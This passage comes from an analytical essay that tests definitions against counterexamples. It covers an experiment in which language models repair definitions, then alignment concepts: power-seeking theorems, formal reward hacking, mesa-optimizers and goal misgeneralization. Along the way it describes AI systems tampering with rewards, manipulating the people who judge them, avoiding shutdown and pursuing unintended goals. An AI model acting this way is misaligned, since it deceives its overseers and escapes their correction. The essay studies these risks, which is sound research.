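(The 21% is hard to square with the rates of 16.7% and 18.0% that Drucker and Mahowald give for the mixed chains with and without a record of earlier rounds.)

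These rates are probably too high. Both authors and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 of the counterexamples from the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of the same set. A person and Opus disagreed 108 times, and Opus accepted the case in 96 of them. But people also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.10 and 0.38, and each person's agreement with Opus was between 0.23 and 0.46. So Opus picked out much the same cases as people did, but had a lower standard for accepting them.

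The chain for the concept "game" started from the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was poker played by a stressed professional who isn't enjoying it. All five people and Opus accepted it, since poker is still a game, and a model revised the definition. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted this too, on the ground that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call it playing a game. Four of the five people said that make-believe without rules is not a game, and the fifth found it plausible that it is.

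This resembles the argument over the picture frame, except that Delta and Gamma could check Cauchy's proof and find that it fails for the frame, whatever they call it. Nobody was trying to prove anything about games, so the raters could appeal only to how people use the word, and they disagreed about that. The procedure also had no way to reject a doubtful counterexample. Each one went straight to the repairing model, so by Opus's own count, most of its repairs addressed faults that did not exist.

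In the mixed chains, Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly for two rounds and then stayed level. The definitions kept growing, from an average of 11 words to 95, and their conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. They became lists of special cases, despite the instruction. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made no real difference. Some chains also repeatedly added and dropped the same requirement. In the Opus chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles came and went about four times per chain, whereas nearly every definition of "to forgive" kept the idea of giving up resentment.

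The definitions grew without getting better, as Lakatos's complaint about ad hoc redefinition would lead us to expect, and Alpha had predicted ever longer theorems. But the experiment can't show that repair goes nowhere without a theorem, because Drucker and Mahowald ran no chains in which the definition served one. Poor counterexamples could produce the same result, and so could a habit of treating longer text as better, which they suggest as a possible cause. The accuracy scores come from a model that accepts almost twice as many counterexamples as people do. No group of people played the game for comparison, and later models may play it better.

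Drucker and Mahowald point out that human philosophers do improve their analyses over long periods, for instance in work on causation. This may be partly because philosophers often want a definition for use in a further argument, where it can fail even if it sorts the familiar cases correctly.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) offer a way to study the search for counterexamples separately. They complained that tests of language models mostly measure whether a model can produce solutions and seldom whether it can refute them, so they built REFUTE, a benchmark in which a model must find counterexamples to subtly incorrect solutions. Whether a solution is wrong does not depend on how people use a word like "game", so a vague concept can't explain a model's failure on this benchmark. To isolate the effect of a theorem, one could give the same models the definition of "polyhedron" and the picture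 frame, but show Cauchy's proof to only half of them.

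## Power-seeking and reward hacking, two alignment terms shaped by theorems

Definitions in AI alignment, unlike those of "game" and "expert", are usually meant for use in arguments. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users want, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Much of the field consists of arguments that some kind of system would be dangerous, or that some way of training it would be safe, and these arguments depend on words such as "power", "goal" and "deception". In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, named the work of clarifying such words *deconfusion*. Its aim, according to MIRI's definition (quoted in LessWrong's *Deconfusion*), is to be able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

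### Arguments about risk in place of proofs

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski 2022) discusses a procedure for testing such arguments. A Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe. The argument should rest on a few explicit assumptions, each as plausible as possible, and reach a meaningful guarantee by sound steps. A Breaker then looks for counterexamples. Some show that an assumption could easily be false, much as a local counterexample refutes a lemma. Others satisfy every stated assumption and still end badly, as Gamma's cylinder met both conditions of the Teacher's theorem and still contradicted it. The Builder then has to argue in more detail or state the missing assumption.

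Suppose the Builder proposes to reward a system whenever people approve of what it does. The Builder assumes that a system that earns high rewards has learned to do what people want. The Breaker describes a system that has instead learned to do whatever produces high rewards. Both systems behave alike in training, so the feedback doesn't show which one has been trained, but the second may later deceive people or take control of the reward signal (wireheading). The Builder can answer that people should also judge hypothetical situations, including ones where the system tampers with its reward, an idea Demski credits to Tom Everitt and colleagues. The Breaker replies that the system might manipulate the people judging these situations. Demski stresses that the Breaker is claiming only that the Builder's argument fails to rule out these outcomes, not that they will happen.

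So the Builder's argument plays the same role as Cauchy's proof, because it splits a large claim into smaller ones that people can attack separately. But the picture frame exists and anyone can count its faces, whereas the system that the Breaker describes may never be built. In the strictest version of the game, any possible failure counts, however improbable. Demski also allows a version where the Builder claims only that the plan will probably work, and must then state the assumptions that make the counterexample unlikely. Adding a condition also leaves more work to do here than in geometry. Once the Teacher restricts his theorem to simple polyhedra, the frame is no longer a counterexample, but a Builder who assumes that the system won't manipulate its judges still has to find a way to build such a system.

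A commenter on Demski's post complained that the procedure leads people to treat one speculative danger after another as real and end up with a contorted plan. The commenter gave the example of a network that has learned from human data and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds, and said that whether it comes to value diamonds or the reward depends on details of training that researchers could study now. Demski replied that the Builder is free to make this argument. That is a fair defence of the rules, but the complaint is a useful warning about how people may apply them. A possible failure refutes the claim that a plan cannot fail, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that the plan probably won't fail.

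### Shimi's warning about early formalization

Demski expects a good game to become more formal as it goes on. Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, warns against hurrying this in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021). He describes the relief of replacing a confused discussion with a formula. Researchers then study the formula and stop checking whether it captures their original idea, a mistake Shimi says he made in his own work on goal-directedness. He advises people to imagine that their definition has failed and look for the reason, to build several toy models that contradict each other, and to start from one application and ask what it requires. The last suggestion is close to Lakatos's view that definitions should come from what a proof needs.

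Shimi does not object to mathematics itself. He cites Alex Turner's account of power-seeking, which relies on simple arguments about symmetry, as one example of good formal work.

### Power as average success

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would share some aims. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps its options open and has plenty of resources. Sceptics replied that this reads human urges into machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to show that the tendency to pursue such aims can follow from the structure of an agent's environment, without assuming any urges.

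They model the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another (sometimes by chance), and a reward for each state. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest expected total reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

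Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of ½, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

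The title's "tend to" also needs a definition, since people could disagree about which reward functions are likely. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments favour the first as favour the second.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and nothing else matters.

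| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. If the ghost has the highest value, swapping its value with either the cherry's or the apple's makes right the better direction. Each assignment that favours death can therefore be turned into two that favour survival.

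Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents do not always tend to seek power in this sense. In their counterexample, one move leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, yet the first move is optimal only one time in three. Three rooms in a row, A, B and C, give the same numbers if one-way doors lead from A to B and from B to C, and a patient agent (γ close to 1) may enter at A or B. Entering at A keeps all three rooms available, but unless A is the best room, the agent only wastes time there on its way to B or C.

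The swapping argument fails here because no single exchange of values turns every case that favours entering at B into one that favours entering at A. It works at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Pac-Man's choice is a fork, since going right can lead to two final outcomes and going left leads to only one. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have a similar structure, because shutdown is a single final outcome. The fork condition is proof-generated, much like "simple" for polyhedra.

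### What the proof did not need

The exchange of values in the Pac-Man table also works for agents that don't choose the best outcome, as long as the exchange changes their choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed reshuffling of its settings makes it favour the second set whenever it had favoured the first. If n reshufflings do this and no two of them ever produce the same settings, the settings that favour the second set outnumber those that favour the first by at least n to one. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour the larger set as the smaller one.

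No counterexample prompted this change. The earlier proof had assumed more than it used, as with Jordan's functions of bounded variation. The new condition still excludes some procedures, such as one that sends Pac-Man to the ghost whatever its settings. No reshuffling of those settings changes its choice, so it is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss learning algorithms that play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where rewards are rare. DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards won't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will stay in the first one if the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and will leave if we swap their values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek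 power in the real world.

The wider concept includes some procedures that few people would say seek anything. For example, a procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random counts as retargetable, and it avoids the ghost two times in three. The word "seek" suggests a purpose, but the theorem is only about how many settings lead to the larger set of outcomes.

An appendix to the first paper revises the concept of power differently, by suggesting that power be measured by the best policy that the agent knows. The original definition gives you the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues also describe an agent that has 10^(10^10) possible actions and can go left, where it has two outcomes to choose from, or right, where it has three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one exact action, which the agent will never find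 by trial and error, but the original definition still gives the right side more power. The revision is sensible, but it comes from an intuition about the word "power" rather than from a step in a proof, and they support it with an example rather than a theorem.

Retargetability does better on the three questions. It comes from examining the proof (though no step had failed), the theorem holds for it, and we can see why the stubborn procedure isn't retargetable. But the theorem is about most settings of a decision procedure, whereas alignment researchers worry about the systems people will build.

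### Whether the theorems apply to real systems

Thorstad (2024) thinks the theorems give this worry little support. His paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, Turner's theorems concern milder aims, such as keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and don't show how far an agent would go.

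He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and from counting reassignments we can learn at most that designers need to use some judgement. He calls another objection the wise fool problem. The agent in the models is clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to describe it.

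Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the point about designers. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some reassignments may be more likely than others, but that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this last claim needs an argument. He seems right, since the Pac-Man table doesn't show which row a programmer would write. Still, the theorems give designers a reason not to expect an agent to accept shutdown by default.

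The second paper partly answers the wise fool problem, because it covers many agents that are neither optimal nor simple. But to apply it to a trained system, we need to know that different rewards in training would give the system different goals, and Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that they would.

Turner himself later came to doubt this link. He thought the first paper had confused the reward that trains an agent with the goal the agent ends up pursuing. Rewards change a network during training, but the trained network need not pursue reward. He now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, though he still likes the mathematics and thinks the second paper is more likely to apply to real agents. The first paper's theorems were sound, but anyone who applied them to trained systems relied on what Lakatos called a hidden lemma, in this case that training on a reward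 makes that reward the agent's goal.

### A definition of reward hacking that fits almost every proxy

Rewards can also go wrong when an agent earns a lot of them without doing what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains reward hacking mainly through examples. An agent might find a bug in the program that calculates its reward, or a robot that earns rewards for cleaning up messes might make more of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. They compare a true reward function, which captures what we want, with a proxy that the agent is trained on. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected totals that a policy π earns under the two functions. The functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

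J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable, and an increase in the proxy never comes with a decrease in the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true value is 1 and theirs is 2. The true reward and this proxy are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. This proxy sometimes gives different scores to policies of equal true value, or equal scores to policies of different true value, but it never scores the worse of two policies higher.

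This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. The true reward averages 1.5 and the proxy 0.5. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ, we can change the policy slightly to raise one reward and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent this, because both sets still leave room for such changes.

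The argument fails if the set of policies is finite, since there may be no policy a small step away. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set with at least two policies that really differ, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They conclude that to prevent hacking, people must limit the available policies, control the optimization, or use methods that don't optimize a reward.

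The restriction to finite sets does come from the step that failed, and the proof explains why larger sets cause trouble. The second of the three questions is more awkward, because "An unhackable proxy is safe to optimize" is true by definition, much as Baltzer's version of Euler's theorem was. We also need to know the true reward to check whether a proxy is unhackable, and we usually don't. We do learn from the work how few pairs of proxy and true reward qualify.

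Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition, so calling a proxy hackable hardly helps us tell good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy that does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward also makes the pair hackable. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, and the existence of that policy is no reason to distrust the proxy. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small disagreements between the rewards, or weighting each one by how likely training is to encounter it. They also warn that a hackable pair need not lead to any actual hacking.

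Later researchers have kept the definition but chosen much smaller sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical and "particularly strict", and proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. The guarantee covers switching from the reference policy to that best policy, but not the policies that training may pass through on the way or reach instead.

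The informal concept has also survived. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues but describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug or gap in its environment, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Skalse and colleagues had considered a similar distinction, between tampering with the reward signal and gaming the reward function. They found it imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering too, so their definition covers both. Separating flawed rewards from faulty environments is still useful to engineers, because a flawed reward usually calls for a new reward function, while a faulty environment usually needs to be repaired.

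## What counts as an optimizer

Alignment researchers had already been debating whether trained networks pursue the reward used to train them. That they do is an assumption implicit in applications of Turner's first theorem. Much of the debate concerned the word "optimizer". Training is itself a form of optimization, usually gradient descent, in which a program adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to improve its score on some objective. Researchers worried that the finished network might also be an optimizer, with a different objective. To say when this happens, they had to define "optimizer", and nearly every definition they tried either included something absurd or excluded something they were worried about.

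### Counting optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that depends only on what a system achieves. We rank all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them and find the share that are at least as good as the actual one. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of 1 divided by that share. For example, if only one random try in a million would do as well, the system has exerted log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power*, which gives this figure, also raises the question of what a "random try" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review, defines the baseline explicitly as a probability distribution over what would happen if we did nothing or took some default action.

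Preferences cause more trouble than the baseline. Any run of 30 coin tosses is one of about a billion possible sequences, so it counts as 30 bits of optimization for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore added two conditions. Describing the system as an optimizer must help us predict it, and there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without attributing a preference to it. He acknowledged that the second condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a mechanism and would not need to call it an optimizer.

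The measure was meant to support the inference that an optimizer helped cause an outcome. The outcome is evidence of an optimizer if it would be very unlikely by chance and ranks high in some simple order of preference.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, needed a definition for a different purpose. In 2018 he worried that people would write programs containing optimizers without realising it. For example, someone might train a controller to earn rewards, and the controller might choose actions by how well they score on a different measure that had so far correlated with the reward. Filan wanted to detect this from the code before anyone ran it. Yudkowsky's second condition doesn't help with this, because anyone who has the code can work out mechanically what the program will do.

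Filan considered definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. One of his two counterexamples, which he credited mainly to Abram Demski, was a bottle cap. Far more water stays in the bottle with the cap than without it, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

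Yudkowsky's conditions exclude the bottle cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer of water in bottles". Filan was uneasy about relying on this, because he thought a system could be an optimizer even if it optimized poorly in complicated ways and was easy to predict from its code. So he looked for a case that is hard to describe mechanically, and chose his own liver. It seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, even though he would be dead and earning nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

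One reader suggested counting such things as *downstream* of an optimizer, as the cap is downstream of its designer. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader wanted a notion of mediation, since the liver affects the bank balance only through health. Filan had no definition to offer, but thought a good one would refer to the algorithm inside the system.

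The inference that Yudkowsky's measure was meant to support holds in both cases. Water that stays in a bottle for years is evidence of an optimizer, the person who designed the cap. The cap and the liver are counterexamples only if we use the measure to identify which object is doing the optimizing.

### Search inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the kind of definition Filan had asked for. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of plans, outputs or the like for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. The bottle cap isn't, because it runs no algorithm and its designer did the searching. The liver isn't one either,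 for the same reason, except that evolution did the searching.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the trained network also searches, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective that guides its search is its mesa-objective. (The paper gives *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*.) Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

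Suppose that we reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and that every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will score equally well. If the doors are blue in the next maze and other objects are red, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training may produce a network that searches for whatever scores high on some objective.
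2. The programmers do not write that objective. Training only favours objectives that lead to good results in training, and many different ones do.
3. In new circumstances the network still searches well, but by its own objective.

The conclusion is that a trained network can competently pursue a goal that nobody intended.

Hubinger defended the emphasis on internal structure in 2021, when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP. The two agents in the maze behave identically in training, so we can't tell from that behaviour which one we will get. That depends on which kinds of network the training process favours, and to study this we need to know what an optimizer looks like inside. Hubinger expected training to often favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules and works in unfamiliar situations.

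Filan tested the phrase "explicitly represents" with a deliberately bad program. It has a variable called `my_utility`, which holds the length of a path, and another called `my_maximizer`, which the programmer has mistakenly set to a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of `my_utility`. This seems right, but it means that we can't identify the objective from that variable alone and have to know what the rest of the program does with it.

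### Missiles, plants and people

Demski objected that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In *Selection vs Control* (2019) he describes *selection* as trying many options, getting feedback on each, and keeping the best, so that only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system gets one attempt and every action counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has only one flight, so it has to keep correcting its path.

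A thermostat is also a controller. It represents a target temperature but doesn't search for anything. Plants are like very complicated thermostats, and Demski thinks they achieve complicated goals without representing any of them explicitly. He suspects a guided missile works mostly from formulas, in which case it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definition, even if it has a simple model of where its target is. A chess program is an optimizer by that definition, because it controls a game by searching through possible moves. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program. He doesn't claim that the distinction between selection and control is the one true distinction, and he admits he can't define it precisely. He objects that a trained network could be a powerful controller with a bad target and no internal search.

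Matthew Barnett made a more awkward objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), where he doubted that human beings meet the definition. Hubinger and colleagues had used people as their main example. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they pursue other things and sometimes decide to have no children. Barnett thought that someone making a decision usually considers at most three or four options, that these options come mostly from habits and rules of thumb, and that nothing in the brain looks like an explicit objective function.

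One reader replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans anything. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on escape. If the prison has five barriers and each works nine times in ten, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying in, but Alice and Bob will arrange for all five to fail together. Bob is therefore a security risk like Alice, even though he lives mostly like Carol. On this view, a system can be dangerous even if it searches only occasionally, as people do when they plan their way out of debt. Hubinger took a similar view on AXRP, calling humans a meaningful but not central example of mesa-optimizers.

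This reply deals with only half of Barnett's objection. It shows that people plausibly search, but not that they represent an objective explicitly. Barnett cared about explicit objectives because researchers who expect every dangerous network to contain an objective function may build tools to find it, and those tools may fail on a network that has none.

### A network that wants keys

Barnett's other example was a small network in a maze with chests and keys. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest takes a key. If keys are scarce in training, going to the nearest key works very well. A simple network could learn to follow the wall until it sees a key and then move towards the key, without any search or explicit objective. In a maze full of keys, it would keep collecting them long after it had enough to open the chests.

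Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. They did not examine whether the network searched internally, so the result confirms the behaviour Barnett predicted but not his explanation of it.

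If Barnett is right about how such a network works, it is a local counterexample. It refutes the lemma that a network must search in order to pursue a wrong goal competently, but it is still an instance of the argument's conclusion. Gamma's triangle from the middle of the flattened cube was also a local counterexample. By Lakatos's fourth rule, we should replace the refuted lemma with a weaker one.

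Hubinger and colleagues had not asserted this lemma. They said in a footnote that they were assuming search was enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient. Unlike Cauchy's lemmas, then, this one was not hidden. But Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, worried that most readers would go on to think only about networks with an explicit search, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function. He wanted them to think about any network that we can reasonably describe as having a goal other than the intended one. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed. He was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are optimizers and keep the claim that their goals can differ from the reward.

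Hubinger gave up less. Barnett had followed his first post with *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), in which an agent learns to land a spacecraft on pads that are always red in training. It follows fixed rules, such as firing one thruster slightly harder than the other when there is red ground to one side, and later steers into a red crater. Hubinger accepted that simple agents could fail like this. He thought that an agent would need real optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, but said he was "pretty uncertain about that". They therefore disagree about a narrower claim, that *dangerous* pursuit of a wrong goal requires search. The key-seeking network can't refute this because it isn't dangerous. Barnett's proposed counterexample was an agent that uses fixed rules to pick among elaborate subroutines, but some of those subroutines search, and Hubinger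 regarded the whole agent as an optimizer whose objective changes with the situation.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues dropped the search condition. In their definition, *goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different one. They contrast this with capability failure, where the agent stops doing anything sensible. They chose a new term partly to avoid depending on a notion of optimization, and they point out that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization.

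To make "appears to pursue" exact, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the other is a mixture of "devices" that each follow some fixed policy. If the reward is low and the mixture of agents explains the path better, the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid, they tested a policy that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07.

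Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. They also made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's behaviour and its critic therefore suggest different goals, and neither is the coin. Looking for the agent's objective in the critic would be the same kind of mistake as trusting the name `my_utility`.

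*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so that it covers networks that do not plan with an explicit model of the world. The paper gives a reason for separating this failure from incompetence. If an agent plans with such a model, improving the model will probably make the agent less incompetent, but may also help it reach the wrong goal if it is planning towards one.

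Unlike Hubinger's concept, the new term can't cover a network that pursues its objective by harmful means in familiar conditions, because it requires low reward in a new environment. It also doesn't help us judge how likely training is to produce such a network, which is the question Hubinger's definition was designed for.

### Convergence to a target

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition that depends on behaviour but still excludes the bottle cap. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes the surroundings, so the definition applies to a thermostat together with its heater and room. If someone opens a window, the room cools and then warms up again. If someone spills the water from a bottle, the cap does nothing to put it back. If Filan's bank balance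 falls, his liver will work as it did before, though he may work more.

One of Filan's readers had similarly suggested that a superintelligent bottle cap with access to machinery would keep the water in under a vast range of conditions, while an ordinary cap does so only under a few.

The table applies three definitions and the simple comparison that Filan attacked. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the cap and learning algorithms such as gradient descent, and Barnett discusses the network. Most of the other entries come from applying the wording.

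| System and supposed target | Better than without it? | Yudkowsky, with both conditions | Internal search (2019) | Flint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap, water in the bottle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liver, bank balance | Yes | Depends on what the observer knows | No | No |
| Thermostat, room temperature | Yes | No, a simple rule describes it | No | Yes, with heater and room |
| Human, getting out of debt | Yes | Yes, for human observers | Disputed | Yes |
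| Key-seeking network, keys | Yes | Until someone works out its rule | No | Yes, in its maze |
| Gradient descent, training score | Yes | Yes, if we can't predict its steps | Yes | Yes |

Only gradient descent satisfies every definition, at least for an observer who can't predict its steps. Flint's definition gives the answers that most people in the debate seemed to want, but it has odd cases too. A marble in a bowl counts as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns when pushed. Flint's definition also excludes some systems that Hubinger's 2019 definition includes. As a commenter on Demski's post pointed out, a system may search thoroughly using a false model of the world and so fail to steer anything. That system would be an optimizer under Hubinger's definition but not under Flint's.

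### Whether anyone barred a monster

The 2019 definition is arguably monster-barring. Right after defining "optimizer", Hubinger and colleagues use the definition to exclude the bottle cap, though no argument about trained networks had failed because of bottle caps. The same clause excludes thermostats and plants, and perhaps people, whom they wanted to include.

The best defence of the clause is that the argument requires it. The argument depends on the network having an internal objective that can differ from the one used in training. A bottle cap has no such objective, so the argument doesn't apply to it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also explains the excluded case, since the designer's search accounts for how well the cap works. The paper acknowledges in a footnote the question of whether search is necessary, while Delta never made a similar admission about his definitions of a polyhedron.

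The defence is stronger, but it justifies only part of the definition. The argument requires a certain sort of objective, and the key-seeking network suggests that a system can have one without searching. Requiring search therefore resembles Beta's restriction of Euler's formula to convex solids, which left out the L-shaped block although Cauchy's proof works for it. The second of the three questions, whether the claim then holds, depends on the footnote's other assumption, that search is sufficient. A spelling checker that looks for the best-scoring correction is an optimizer by this definition, but it hardly has a goal in the world that could go wrong.

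Yudkowsky's clause about better descriptions follows from his purpose, and he wrote it ten years before Filan published the example of the cap. If we call something an optimizer in order to predict it, we gain nothing when a simpler description lets us predict it just as well. The clause looks more like monster-barring because it excludes the cap without referring to what is inside it, but it fails only when we use it for Filan's purpose.

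The charge hardly applies to goal misgeneralization, because it excludes less than its predecessor did. The concept came from noticing that one condition in the argument was unnecessary, much as Turner and Tadepalli found that their theorem didn't need optimal agents. Experiments also support the claim that this failure can happen. The definition leaves out an agent that merely gets lost, because such an agent shows no sign of a goal.

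Flint's definition did not come from a broken argument either, but he probably didn't choose it just to get the right answers about caps and livers, since it also admits marbles. It has also proved useful to Shah, who used it to restate the case for AI risk. In this argument, AI systems that succeed at more tasks will have to cope with more kinds of disturbance, which could include attempts to switch them off. The argument relies directly on robustness and doesn't mention search. Shah thought a drawback of the definition was that it can't express what a system is *trying* to do.

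When Filan later reviewed his post, he still endorsed it and said its main contribution was to ask for a definition of an optimizer that avoids both counterexamples. Ideally, people could use such a definition to tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer. As far as he knew, nobody had found one, so he did not think he had started a fruitful public conversation. That seems a little harsh, since the 2019 paper used his example and much of the later debate was about that paper's definition. But none of the proposals described so far would let someone inspect an arbitrary network and determine whether it is an optimizer.

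### Measuring goal-directedness

More recent work replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of degree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on this idea by measuring how much it helps.

Their main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, at random. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We consider all the policies that are as random as possible for a given average success at getting cheese, and choose the one that best predicts the mouse. Here it is the policy that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the improvement in the average logarithm of the predicted probability, compared with guessing at random:

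(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behavior is equally unlikely to be accidental.

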